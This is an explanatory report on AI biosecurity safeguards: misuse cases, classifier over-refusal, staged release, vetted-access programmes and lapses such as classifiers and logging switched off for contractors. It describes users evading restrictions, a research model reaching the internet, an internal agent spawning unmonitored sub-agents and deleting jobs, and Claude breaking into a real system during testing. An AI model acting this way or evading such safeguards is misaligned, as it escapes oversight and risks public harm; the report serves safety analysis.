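BioTIER labeled questions as dangerous in advance, but a developer monitoring real users has to judge without such labels. The five biology cases in Anthropic's September report, some mentioned earlier, show how difficult this is. All five involved people who accessed Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

| Users | Work | How they hid | What the classifiers did |
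|---|---|---|---|
| A platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists | A grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Routed traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention | Blocked the application |
| One researcher, over several weeks | Planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Used rented US servers and a privacy-focused email provider | Kept the work on the weakest models |
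| A customer of a reseller with more than a dozen clients | A grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Went through the reseller, which used a random email address and anonymous US servers | Allowed it |
| One researcher in a state-supported programme | A collection of venom molecules and software to optimise them | Evaded the regional restrictions | Allowed most of it |
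| One researcher in a national programme | Redesigning toxins by computer | Evaded the regional restrictions and kept descriptions vague | Allowed most of it |

Anthropic names the models in only two of the five cases. The bird flu researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, and the orthopoxvirus application came from Opus 5. None of the five cases involved the more capable Fable or Mythos models.

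The classifiers worked as the company had designed them. They blocked the chikungunya application because they covered making a virus more dangerous. The orthopoxvirus application got through because it proposed weakening a virus by removing a gene. However, learning which gene lets a virus evade the immune system is just as useful to someone who wants to preserve that ability or transfer it to another virus. Opus 5 drafted the whole application, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour, which is also relevant to how much a person could get from brief access to a newer model.

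The venom and toxin projects were even harder to classify. Both had stated medical aims, and some medicines come from such substances. Botulinum toxin, which several countries once pursued as a weapon, now treats migraines and muscle spasms. But the venom collection included molecules that could cause paralysis as well as ones that could relieve pain.

### Why intent is hard to judge

Anthropic could not determine whether any of these researchers wanted to cause harm. The signs that made it suspicious all have possible innocent explanations. Anyone in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude, so hiding it shows a willingness to break the company's rules but is weak evidence of an interest in weapons. The chikungunya application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute, and armed forces also study vaccines. The toxin researcher told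 Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports, which might indicate a secret weapons programme or ordinary caution about unpublished work.

A conversation may not reveal whether a user's work is harmful, even if the user is honest. In a compartmentalised programme like Biopreparat, a scientist can sincerely describe their work as defensive and be wrong. Anthropic thinks that openly stated malice usually comes from less sophisticated users, because a capable attacker would know to hide it. A filter that looks for stated intent would therefore tend to catch people who are less able to carry out an attack.

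After Anthropic banned the chikungunya platform's accounts, the operator returned, and the company found Claude helping to edit the project's research outputs. These emphasised that the altered virus had lost functions rather than gained them. The follow-up led Anthropic to infer that the research had gone beyond a proposal, but it did not show what the research was for.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such work is. They also provide little information about users in countries where Claude is available. In a separate check of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, the company found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had harmful uses. The company says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

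### The cost of refusing too much

Nearly everyone who asks a model about biology has a legitimate reason, so even an accurate filter can block many more harmless requests than dangerous ones. In a made-up example where 100 of every million requests are dangerous, a filter that blocks 95% of those and 1% of the rest would block 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Halving the share of harmless requests blocked would let about 5,000 more of them through, which explains why developers may accept a filter that misses slightly more dangerous requests.

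SecureBio notes that excessive refusals could hinder clinicians, students and researchers. The low rates of wrongful refusal it measured suggest that this was uncommon on most general-purpose models it tested. But wrongful refusals mostly affect people whose work is close to what models are meant to refuse, including researchers developing vaccines and treatments for dangerous diseases.

Refusals can also lead users to other models, as they did on the chikungunya platform, whose developer wanted to keep its academic customers happy. Claude itself wrote much of the code that redirected the customers' questions, because the developer had presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. Many legitimate scientists would describe the problem the same way, and some presumably switch models because of it.

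Filters that blocked everything that might help an expert team make a novel weapon would also block a great deal of useful biology, more than filters aimed only at novices would. In February, Anthropic said it was unclear whether any way of making the risk from such teams very low would be worth the loss to society. It has since put broader biology limits on Fable 5 and then relaxed some of them.

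The right response to BioTIER's 149 prompts about research open to misuse depends on who is asking, which a classifier cannot determine from the words alone. Based on its five cases, Anthropic similarly now thinks that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is to check the users first.

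## Staged release and access for vetted users

A developer can vet users of a powerful model only if it has not already opened the model to everyone. In a staged release, the developer gives access to progressively wider groups and decides at each stage whether to continue. Developers never release some models to the public, and they release others in a restricted form while a smaller group uses a fuller version.

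OpenAI drew attention to staged release with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It published a small version and held back the largest, saying that people might use it for misleading news, spam or impersonation. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the largest in November, after OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A later article, *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, says that withholding GPT-2 looked partly like a publicity stunt. OpenAI published the model's weights at each stage, so it could delay the next release but not withdraw an earlier one, whereas the developer of a hosted model can do both.

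### The steps from research to general release

| Stage | Who gains access | What the developer should know first | Can it undo the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research use | The teams that train and test the model | That the model cannot get out of its test environment | Yes, by stopping the job, unless the model has already affected outside systems |
| Staff use | Employees, and AI agents working for them | How the model behaves and whether monitoring would catch problems | Yes, by switching off internal access |
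| Outside testers | Government institutes, consultancies, bug bounty participants | That the testers can keep the model and their findings secure | Mostly, though testers keep what they learned |
| Vetted customers | Approved organisations or people | What the model could do for an attacker, and whether each customer is trustworthy | Mostly, by withdrawing approval |
| General release | Anyone with an account | Whether the filters withstand determined attack | Partly. The developer can tighten the filters or withdraw the model, but users keep their answers |

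Developers do not always take these steps in this order. Outside testers often start while staff are using a model, and one model can be at two stages at once if the developer offers it in two versions.

Problems can begin at the research stage. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, says that frontier training now runs without a live internet connection and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

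The same document requires a model to pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case is more demanding than a list of test results because somebody has to explain why the results justify going ahead. For biology, that would mean explaining why a filter that held up in testing should also hold up against an attacker with months to spend on it.

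A review is effective only to the extent that reviewers can stop a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for revenue, make the final decision on those recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI may not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. It must have safeguards in place for a "Critical" model during development, regardless of its release plans. OpenAI says its stricter requirements have slowed its releases, so they evidently have some effect, but the delays do not show whether the reviews would catch a biological danger.

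Outsiders tend to pay less attention to staff use of a model before release because the developer has not yet announced the model. Anthropic wrote in February that it had deployed Claude Opus 4.6 inside the company before releasing it, as it had with its other frontier models. In analysing internal use, it mainly considered whether the model might sabotage the company's work. Tests of the model's own behaviour do little to address the separate problem of an employee misusing it.

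Outside testers could correct a developer's mistakes, but only on the subjects the developer lets them examine. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment, notes that the company gave third parties a nearly final version of the model to review for other dangers, such as those from autonomous behaviour, but disclosed no such review for chemical and biological risk. The critique recommends one because Anthropic's judgement relied largely on subjective evidence and the company had become less confident in that judgement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, describes four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) working on site to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their access sounds unusually close, and the protocol covers disputes,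 conflicts of interest and publication, but none of the four specialises in biology.

Finding no misuse during an early stage of release is weak evidence that general release would be safe. Suppose 1,000 vetted customers use a model for several months and the developer finds no misuse. Even if the developer would have noticed every case, by a standard statistical rule of thumb this result rules out only misuse rates above about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. A rate of 3 in 10,000 would still mean 300 hostile users in a million. The developer also chose these customers for being trustworthy, so they are not a random sample of the public. An early stage is much more useful for finding common problems, such as a filter that blocks ordinary work or a service where someone forgot to turn the filter on.

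### Fable and Mythos: one model, two sets of restrictions

Anthropic stopped the release of Mythos Preview at the fourth stage. It explained in the system card that it decided not to make the model generally available because of the model's large increase in capabilities. Instead, it gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity through Project Glasswing, and later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

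In June 2026, Anthropic released its next-generation model in two versions. It made Claude Fable 5 available to the public and limited Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with some safeguards relaxed, to Glasswing participants and selected biology researchers. HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, reported at the launch that Fable 5 redirected certain sensitive queries to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. By August, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback model.

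At launch, the classifier redirected almost every question about biology. Anthropic explained that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that its tests showed the model could significantly help a malicious user. The company did not yet have a classifier precise enough to separate harmless questions from dangerous ones. Waiting for one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

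An imprecise classifier can still miss little if it stops nearly everything, but then it also stops harmless questions. Someone who wanted help understanding a blood test got the weaker model's answer, and so did a student revising for an exam. This harms users less than a refusal would, since they still get an answer.

Redirecting a question to a weaker model is safe only if that model would not give dangerous help either. The orthopoxvirus grant application described earlier came from Opus 5, which was answering Fable 5's redirected questions by August.

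### What supported the change in August

To narrow the filter, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked it. In its tests, the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85% across its products. Health questions, biology lessons and much clinical work now mostly go to Fable 5.

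The 85% drop in redirected questions shows that the new classifier interrupts users less often, but not how many dangerous requests it misses. Suppose the old filter stopped 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and the new one stops 150. The drop is 85% whether those 150 include all ten dangerous requests or only five. Anthropic says only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and for research that could be used for good or harm. It does not give the rate of missed dangerous requests before or after the change.

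There are still reasons to think the change was fairly safe. The launch filter deliberately blocked questions that were very probably harmless, to leave a wide safety margin, and most of the questions the change unblocked seem to have been of that kind. Fable 5 also continued to redirect questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which is why Anthropic says the model is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

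The company also had a commercial reason to relax the filter. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the interventions as a major complaint among developers. It cites Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said his users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting cautiously and meant to improve. Starting strict and loosening later is the safer order, but it creates steady pressure to loosen, because customers complain when a filter blocks harmless questions but not when it lets dangerous ones through.

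### How Anthropic offers version 5.2

The arrangement continued with version 5.2 in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations that want Mythos apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists or the Cyber Verification Program for security teams.

Approved biologists still get models with safeguards. Anthropic says its life sciences programme gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are "more permissive for biology-related work". An approved scientist can therefore ask about more than the public can, but some requests should still fail.

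The restrictions reduce performance only slightly for many kinds of scientific work. Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks for AI agents, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. The benchmark covers science in general, so the difference would be far larger for a virologist.

Biologists waited longer than security teams for this access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), they were still mostly limited to Opus-class models in late August, though the company had enrolled the first participants in a Mythos programme it was setting up with the US government. In the same announcement, the company offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but a subscription alone does not exempt them from the filters.

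Approved customers can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Between the launches of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had to make Mythos 5 unavailable because of US export controls. It later restored access for a set of American organisations with government approval. A developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model even after customers have started to rely on it, so a laboratory that builds its work around one needs a plan for losing access.

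### How vetting works

A virologist at a vaccine institute, for example, might want help designing a weakened virus. The developer's filters would block most of her questions, so she would ask for an exemption.

The developer first has to establish that an applicant is who she claims to be. An email address from her institute is some evidence, but a thief could be using it, so a careful developer would also check an identity document or contact the institute through a number it found independently. Identity checks mainly stop impostors and people who have reason to hide, and they don't show what a real scientist intends.

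A developer can next check whether the applicant's institution exists, has published relevant research and has a committee that reviews dangerous experiments. OpenAI considers such indicators of governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls, for its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, and admits only selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Checking institutions takes less work than checking people, and it draws on what institutions know about their staff. But the developer then depends on how carefully the institutions oversee those staff.

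The applicant must then explain her purpose. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires organisations to describe themselves and their proposed uses. A stated purpose proves little on its own, because an attacker can also describe a vaccine project. It is more useful once she has access, because the developer can compare her requests to the model with the purpose she gave.

A trustworthy scientist with poor security is still a danger, so the developer should ask how the scientist's institute protects its accounts, including whether it keeps API keys out of shared files and closes accounts when people leave. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists strong security and governance controls among the conditions for using GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised biology model.

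If the developer approves her, it has to decide the scope of the exemption. It could switch off the biology classifier or allow only the topics her project needs. It could also limit her to a weaker model or set an end date. A narrow scope reduces what a thief or a hostile user could get, but the developer then has to make another decision for each new project. Scope also matters for security teams, since a company that needs Mythos to look for software flaws has no obvious need for its help with virology.

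For monitoring, the default for Mythos customers is the 30-day data retention described earlier. Exempt users are harder to monitor than the public because the developer has agreed to let them ask about dangerous viruses. So the developer has to look for other warning signs, such as questions outside the stated project, use at odd hours from a new location, or a sudden jump in volume.

The last element is withdrawing the exemption, which the developer can do within minutes, although deciding to do so may take much longer. A scientist whose work changes direction has usually done nothing wrong, and an abrupt ban could stop useful research. Temporarily restoring the ordinary filters while the developer looks into the change would often be a sensible compromise.

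The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, has proposed a framework of this general kind for biological AI tools.

### Anthropic's exemptions in February 2026

Anthropic reported in February that it manually vetted the users it exempted from its classifiers. The largest allocation was up to 10,000 exemptions at one life sciences company. Anthropic had moved to granting exemptions to individuals in November 2025.

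The move to individual exemptions was an improvement because an exemption for a whole organisation covers everyone who can use its account, including people who join later or have nothing to do with biology. With individual exemptions, the developer can see who asked a question and remove one person without cutting off the rest.

The size of the largest allocation limits the benefit. Reviewing 10,000 people for half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, or more than two years for one full-time employee, so a developer would probably have to accept much of the customer's own list. Exemptions for named individuals would then help with tracing misuse, but the customer would still decide whom to trust.

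### OpenAI's programmes and Google's

OpenAI runs a trusted access programme for biology that covers its ordinary models, and a separate programme for GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology, drug discovery and medical research. In February 2025, Google similarly invited research organisations to become trusted testers of its AI co-scientist, a system built on Gemini that proposes hypotheses and research plans.

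| Programme | What users get | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards | Life science professionals and organisations |
| OpenAI, trusted access for biology | Ordinary OpenAI models for biological work | Organisations that describe themselves and their uses |
| OpenAI, special access programme | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services | Selected institutions with service agreements |
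| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | A specialised biology model | Organisations doing legitimate research to improve health, with strong security and governance |
| Google, AI co-scientist (2025) | Early use of a research assistant | Research organisations |

Google's programme was mainly a trial of a new product with suitable users, and is less clearly an exemption from biology filters. Anthropic and OpenAI both loosen restrictions for users they have vetted, but OpenAI also keeps its most capable biology model separate from its general ones. In principle, this keeps the most dangerous abilities away from the public. It works only as long as the general models are much weaker at biology, and OpenAI's need for a trusted access tier for those models too suggests that they are capable enough to cause concern.

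OpenAI also released GPT-Rosalind in stages. In April 2026, it opened the model as a research preview for selected business customers. About five months later, it made the model available worldwide to eligible organisations through trusted access, according to an 11 September update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

According to the update, eligible organisations will continue to get new Rosalind models as they come out. This is convenient for scientists, but approval for today's model can carry over to a much more capable one. Security that was good enough in April may be too weak for a model that helps attackers far more. A stricter programme would repeat at least the security checks whenever the model's abilities crossed a new threshold.

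Vetted-access programmes mostly serve organisations. An independent researcher or a small clinic in a poor country may have an equally good reason to request access but find it much harder to prove.

### How vetted access can fail

An approved user may be hostile from the start or become hostile later. The FBI's chief suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was a biodefence researcher at a US Army laboratory, who would presumably have passed checks on his identity, employer and purpose. Vetting reduces the number of people with access, but approved users have more skill and better equipment than the average member of the public, so a hostile one could do more with the model than a hostile novice could.

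The more scientists receive exemptions, the more likely it is that one of them wants to cause mass harm. Nobody knows how rare such people are among approved scientists, but if the rate were one in 100,000, a group of 300 would have about a 0.3% chance of including one, and a group of 10,000 about a 10% chance. Whatever the rate, the chance rises almost in proportion to the size of the group while it remains small, so a programme that grows thirtyfold needs better monitoring to stay equally safe.

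Stolen credentials can give an attacker access even when no approved user has bad intent. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some recent attempts to misuse its models involved stolen or misappropriated credentials from business customers. The company says such attempts are difficult to detect unless it can monitor traffic and notice unusual behaviour.

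The risk of theft also grows with the number of accounts. If each account had a 0.1% chance of theft per year, a programme with 300 accounts would have about a 26% chance of at least one theft in a year, and a programme with 10,000 would average about ten. Most thieves probably want free computing power or help with fraud, and would never ask about viruses. But a thief can sell a key to someone who would, and an exempt key is worth more to that buyer than a jailbreak, because the model answers fully and the buyer does not have to work around the filter.

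Stolen keys are harder to spot at businesses with zero data retention. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on a proposed solution, which would keep the data in cloud storage that the customer controls and run automated checks on it there. The company planned to phase this in from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data, and some existing customers of the cybersecurity programme could do the same with Mythos 5.2. Anthropic mentions no equivalent exception for the life sciences programme.

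The new system should help most when both the customer and the developer want to catch an intruder. It may be less reliable when the customer is the one misusing the model, since the customer controls the storage.

An institution also has a reason to vouch for too many people. It suffers when its scientists have to wait for access, but it would bear only a small part of the harm from an epidemic. One account can also hide many users, as the reseller and the virology platform in Anthropic's September cases show. Neither is described as a vetted customer, but each was an intermediary for a dozen or more users whom Anthropic had not checked.

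State programmes are the hardest to vet because a government laboratory can supply real identities, a real institution, excellent security and a medical purpose that its own scientists believe. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, commenting on the September cases, points out that Anthropic blocked the work voluntarily and that no legal guardrails prevent such use. A developer therefore cannot rely on checking whether an applicant holds the right licence and must judge foreign research programmes itself, which an AI company is not well equipped to do.

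### The case for giving defenders early access

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that frontier AI should give a meaningful advantage to the people who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. On this view, attackers will eventually get abilities like those of Mythos, through another company's weaker safeguards or through published weights. If defenders don't get them earlier, they lose months they could have used to prepare.

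A public filter is often most likely to stop the people who most need an exemption. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose developers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that came from research on snake venom components that cause a sharp drop in blood pressure.

The value of early access depends on how quickly defenders can use it. Axios noted in April 2026 that few drugs discovered or designed by AI had reached clinical trials, and that no fully AI-designed drug had completed phase three, the large trials that normally precede approval. A few months' lead on a model may therefore make little difference to a vaccine that takes years to test and manufacture, while an attacker does not need regulatory approval. Early access is more valuable for tools that defenders can deploy quickly, such as software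 for detecting outbreaks or screening DNA orders.

The slow pace of medicine can also be a reason not to delay access. If a treatment takes years to reach patients, each month of delay at the start may make it arrive a month later, and during an outbreak many more people could die as a result.

The benefit also depends on what researchers could use instead. On a protein design test, in which models create new proteins that attach to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scores 85.1% and the cheaper Opus 5.5 scores 82.6% without safeguards. On tasks like this one, Opus 5.5 might give a vetted biologist most of the help that Mythos 5.2 would, so a cautious developer could begin by exempting vetted users from safeguards on Opus 5.5 only. But an attacker who obtained an exempt key would get most of that help too, so an exemption on Opus 5.5 needs nearly as much care as one on Mythos 5.2.

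Vetted access looks best when the alternative is to loosen the filter for everyone. Giving a few hundred named scientists narrow exemptions, with good account security and active monitoring, exposes far fewer dangerous abilities to far fewer people than a permissive public model would. It also reaches many of the researchers who could do the most good with those abilities. The argument weakens as the number of exemptions grows. If a single company has 10,000 exemptions, the developer is relying mainly on that company's hiring, account security and willingness to report its own staff.

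## Contractors, staff and partners who use models without filters

Customers have to ask for an exemption from the filters, and the developer can refuse. Many other people, including employees, outside testers and the contractors who rate a model's answers, use unfiltered models because their work for the developer requires it. Together they can far outnumber the exempt customers. Anthropic's largest customer allocation was 10,000 exemptions, but about 50,000 people used its human feedback platforms while the biology classifiers there were off.

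### Why developers need unfiltered models

The most familiar reason for giving contractors, staff and partners models without filters is to test capabilities, since filters and refusals would hide what a model can do. Developers also compare jailbroken answers with a reduced-refusal model's answers to see how much less detailed the jailbroken ones are.

Building a classifier also requires unfiltered model output. The classifier learns from examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, and a model that refuses to write the harmful ones is little help in producing them. The developer then has to test the classifier on realistic harmful answers to find out which ones it misses.

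Collecting human feedback is a less obvious reason to give contractors a model without filters. Contractors talk to the model, compare its answers and mark the better one, and the developer trains the model on their choices. If a contractor asks something dangerous and a classifier cuts the conversation off, the developer doesn't learn whether the model would have refused by itself. Turning the classifier off therefore makes this work easier, but only when it deals with dangerous topics. The biology classifier can stay on for contractors who rate poems or computer code without making their work harder.

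Red-teamers need some safeguard layers turned off and others left on, depending on which one they are attacking. Outside evaluators often need the same freedom as staff. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that cybersecurity evaluators and some early-access partners get models with reduced safeguards so they can measure abilities accurately and do defensive work.

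Developers can keep records of how the model is used in all of these jobs. A company can let a red-teamer ask the model anything and still store each conversation, record who had it and have someone review a sample.

### How one setting turned off both blocking and logging

Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers in May 2025, but people on its human feedback platforms went on using the models without them until April 2026. The company disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web, requests from the platforms carried a label that was meant only for internal use and switched off the blocking.

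The flag also switched off the logging. Flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", so reviewers would not have come across a worrying conversation in their normal work. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, but nobody had a reason to search them.

Such a flag was probably created for employees who test models on dangerous biology, since they would otherwise keep triggering the classifier and flood reviewers with false alarms. Exempting a small number of known staff is tolerable, but extending the exemption to tens of thousands of outsiders was a serious mistake. The outsiders had around 133 million exchanges with the models, or about 2,700 each on average, and the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations on any subject.

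The classifiers are the only safeguard that The Next Web describes as missing, so the models may still have refused direct requests for help with a weapon. Those refusals probably would not have stopped someone who used a well-known jailbreak.

### Why vendor screening did not make up for it

Anthropic left it to outside vendors to vet the people on the platforms. Many "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people who seek a known weapon. Anthropic adds in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

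A red-teaming job would also have been good cover. Red-teamers are paid to ask harmful questions, so a colleague who saw the conversation would have had no reason to worry.

Better screening would have helped, but it has limits. A vendor that hires people to compare answers normally wants to verify their identity and their ability to do the work. Neither check would exclude someone with a clean record and a private interest in weapons. The vendors also had no particular reason to screen more closely, because Anthropic did not know that the classifiers were off and so could not have told them.

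### What Anthropic's search found

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent on the platforms during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Where the flagged transcripts came from | Number | How many staff read, according to The Next Web |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 | None mentioned |
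| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, but they did find a handful of conversations that could have had both good and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short.

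That conclusion is probably right, because very few people want a biological weapon, no one announced to the contractors that the filters were off, and only 62 flagged transcripts out of a huge number lacked an obvious explanation. But the search is less conclusive for some kinds of user than for others.

The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part. If 35 of the 378 had been truly concerning, a random sample of 30 would still have had about a 5% chance of containing none of them. A hostile contractor would also most likely have been among the red-teamers, given how easily Anthropic says one could have got that job. Reading all 378 transcripts would not have taken long, but it might not have settled the matter, because someone assigned to ask harmful questions and someone who wants the answers can write identical messages. Comparing each red-teamer's questions with the assignment would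 be a better check.

Short conversations are only moderately reassuring, because a novice who needed dozens of answers could have got them in dozens of short conversations over months of access. Investigators who review each transcript separately could miss this. They could instead count each person's biology questions over the whole period and read the complete record of anyone who asked an unusual number.

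Sonnet 5 also read what people wrote, but the danger is sometimes in the answer to a bland question, such as a request to continue or to explain a step. Any AI model that reads this much text will also miss some harmful messages. Anthropic can estimate how many, because it knows which red-teaming exercises were about biology and can count how many of those Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

A search for incidents can fail because it leaves out relevant transcripts, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. In July, the company used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for cybersecurity tests in which its models might have reached the internet by mistake. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group. That set contained a fourth incident in which Claude had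 broken into a real system. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

The biology search covered every human message from the affected period, so it was less exposed to this problem. It would still have missed a platform that nobody knew was affected.

### The contractors who obtained an API key

In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company about a different problem on the same platforms. The Next Web reported that the tip was correct, and that a handful of people working for data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and were running models unrelated to their assigned work.

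The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave contractors access to Mythos Preview without classifiers that block biological misuse. Anthropic had withheld this model from the public, yet it had less protection than the weaker models available to ordinary customers.

Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or broke into the company's core networks. But most of the exposure had happened before the company responded, and it learned of the incident from a tip rather than its own monitoring.

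The contractors in this case deliberately went beyond what they were allowed to do, so they are individually more worrying than the 50,000 people who used the tools they had been given. However, wanting to try a powerful model is a far more common motive than wanting a weapon. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs, and he agrees that biological misuse is unlikely. He worries much more that someone might have used the key to collect the model's answers and train a rival model on them.

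### What Anthropic can see of its own staff

Employees usually have better access than contractors. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes the models that AI companies use internally as "typically more capable and less constrained" than those they offer the public. Much of that access is necessary. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of the flagged transcripts (63%), and presumably most came from people whose job is to test or build safeguards. An employee with bad intentions would be hard to distinguish from these staff.

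Anthropic monitors how its staff use its models, but mainly to catch the models misbehaving. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the August report, the company uses other Claude models to check a large share of the work that AI agents do internally for deception, sabotage, weakened security and attempts to avoid oversight. Staff read around 50 of the most suspicious cases a week. An employee asking how to grow a pathogen fits none of those categories. The monitoring also leaves out some non-coding use, though the company logs most of that traffic.

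Anthropic's monitoring of agents also had gaps. In one case in the report, an employee whose use nobody was monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task in a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran without permission checks or monitoring. Anthropic found out because the agent deleted other people's computing jobs, and a less disruptive mistake might have gone on for much longer.

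At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models as agents. That should catch more misbehaving agents, but it would do little to detect a person who types questions into a chat window. A developer that wants to detect biological misuse by staff therefore needs a separate check. For example, it could run the biology classifier on employees' conversations without blocking anything, and compare what it flags with each person's job.

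### Attaching the classifier to the model

The feedback platforms lost their protection because the classifier covered only some routes to the models. Customers' requests went through it, but contractors' requests to the same kinds of model did not. A safer design runs the classifier wherever the model runs and requires approval for every unfiltered use.

In August, after its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said it was building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the company intends. These controls are for agents, but the same approach would suit a feedback platform.

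A protective default would not have been enough by itself, because the internal-use flag was already an exception to a default and it spread to people it was never meant for. An exception needs a named owner, a list of the people it covers and an expiry date. If the flag had expired every three months, someone would have had to explain at least three times why 50,000 contractors needed it.

It would also help to split the flag into two settings, one for blocking and one for logging, so that a mistake with the blocking setting still leaves a record for reviewers to find.

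### Listing every way to reach a model

Anthropic's regular checks of its classifiers covered servers run by Anthropic, Amazon and Google, so they could not detect a gap on the feedback platforms. The February risk report also omitted those platforms. Both failures happened because Anthropic lacked a complete list of every way to reach each model, who uses it and which safeguards are on.

The computers that run the model can record where each request comes from. A list of platforms built from these records is more reliable than one written from memory, because a platform that people forgot will appear as unexplained traffic. Some of the security work Anthropic began in April 2026 makes such a list easier to keep. The company retired old configurations and shared internal services, which leaves less to list, and it now requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they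 communicate.

### Noticing when a filter is off

A classifier that is off produces no complaints, because the model simply answers, whereas one that blocks too much produces them within hours. Mowshowitz remarks that mistakes like these often last a long time and affect a great many conversations. In another example from the August report, filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data were misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing.

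The remedy is to regularly test each route with a prompt that the classifier should block, and to raise an alarm if the prompt gets through. Anthropic already does this for customers. A daily test on the feedback platforms would probably have exposed the gap on the first day instead of after eleven months.

Developers can also watch for block counts that are too low. The platforms handled roughly 400,000 exchanges a day, some of them from red-teamers trying to get harmful biological information out of the models. A working classifier would have blocked some of the red-teamers' requests, so a count of zero should have looked strange. Developers can only check a platform's count if they know the platform exists, which is another reason to make the inventory first.

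### Checking suppliers and partners

Anthropic relied on its vendors to decide who was trustworthy and on a partner to keep test models off the internet. The second arrangement also failed when a misconfiguration in the partner's test environment led to the July incidents. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to verify the configuration before each evaluation, keep API keys outside the test environment, and monitor the model continuously so that testers can stop a run that exceeds its permitted limits.

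Under these rules, someone has to carry out checks instead of trusting the supplier. But the rules apply only to cybersecurity testing and mostly restrict the model. A biology vendor would need rules that restrict people, such as limits on who may use the unfiltered version, from which account, and for which assignment.

A Just Security article recommends that AI companies manage foreign employees' access with technology control plans, which US exporters already use to document who may work with a controlled technology and under what conditions. The US government looks for these plans to include staff screening, training, physical and information security, self-evaluation and commitment from management. The plans could also record which contractors may use a model without biology filters.

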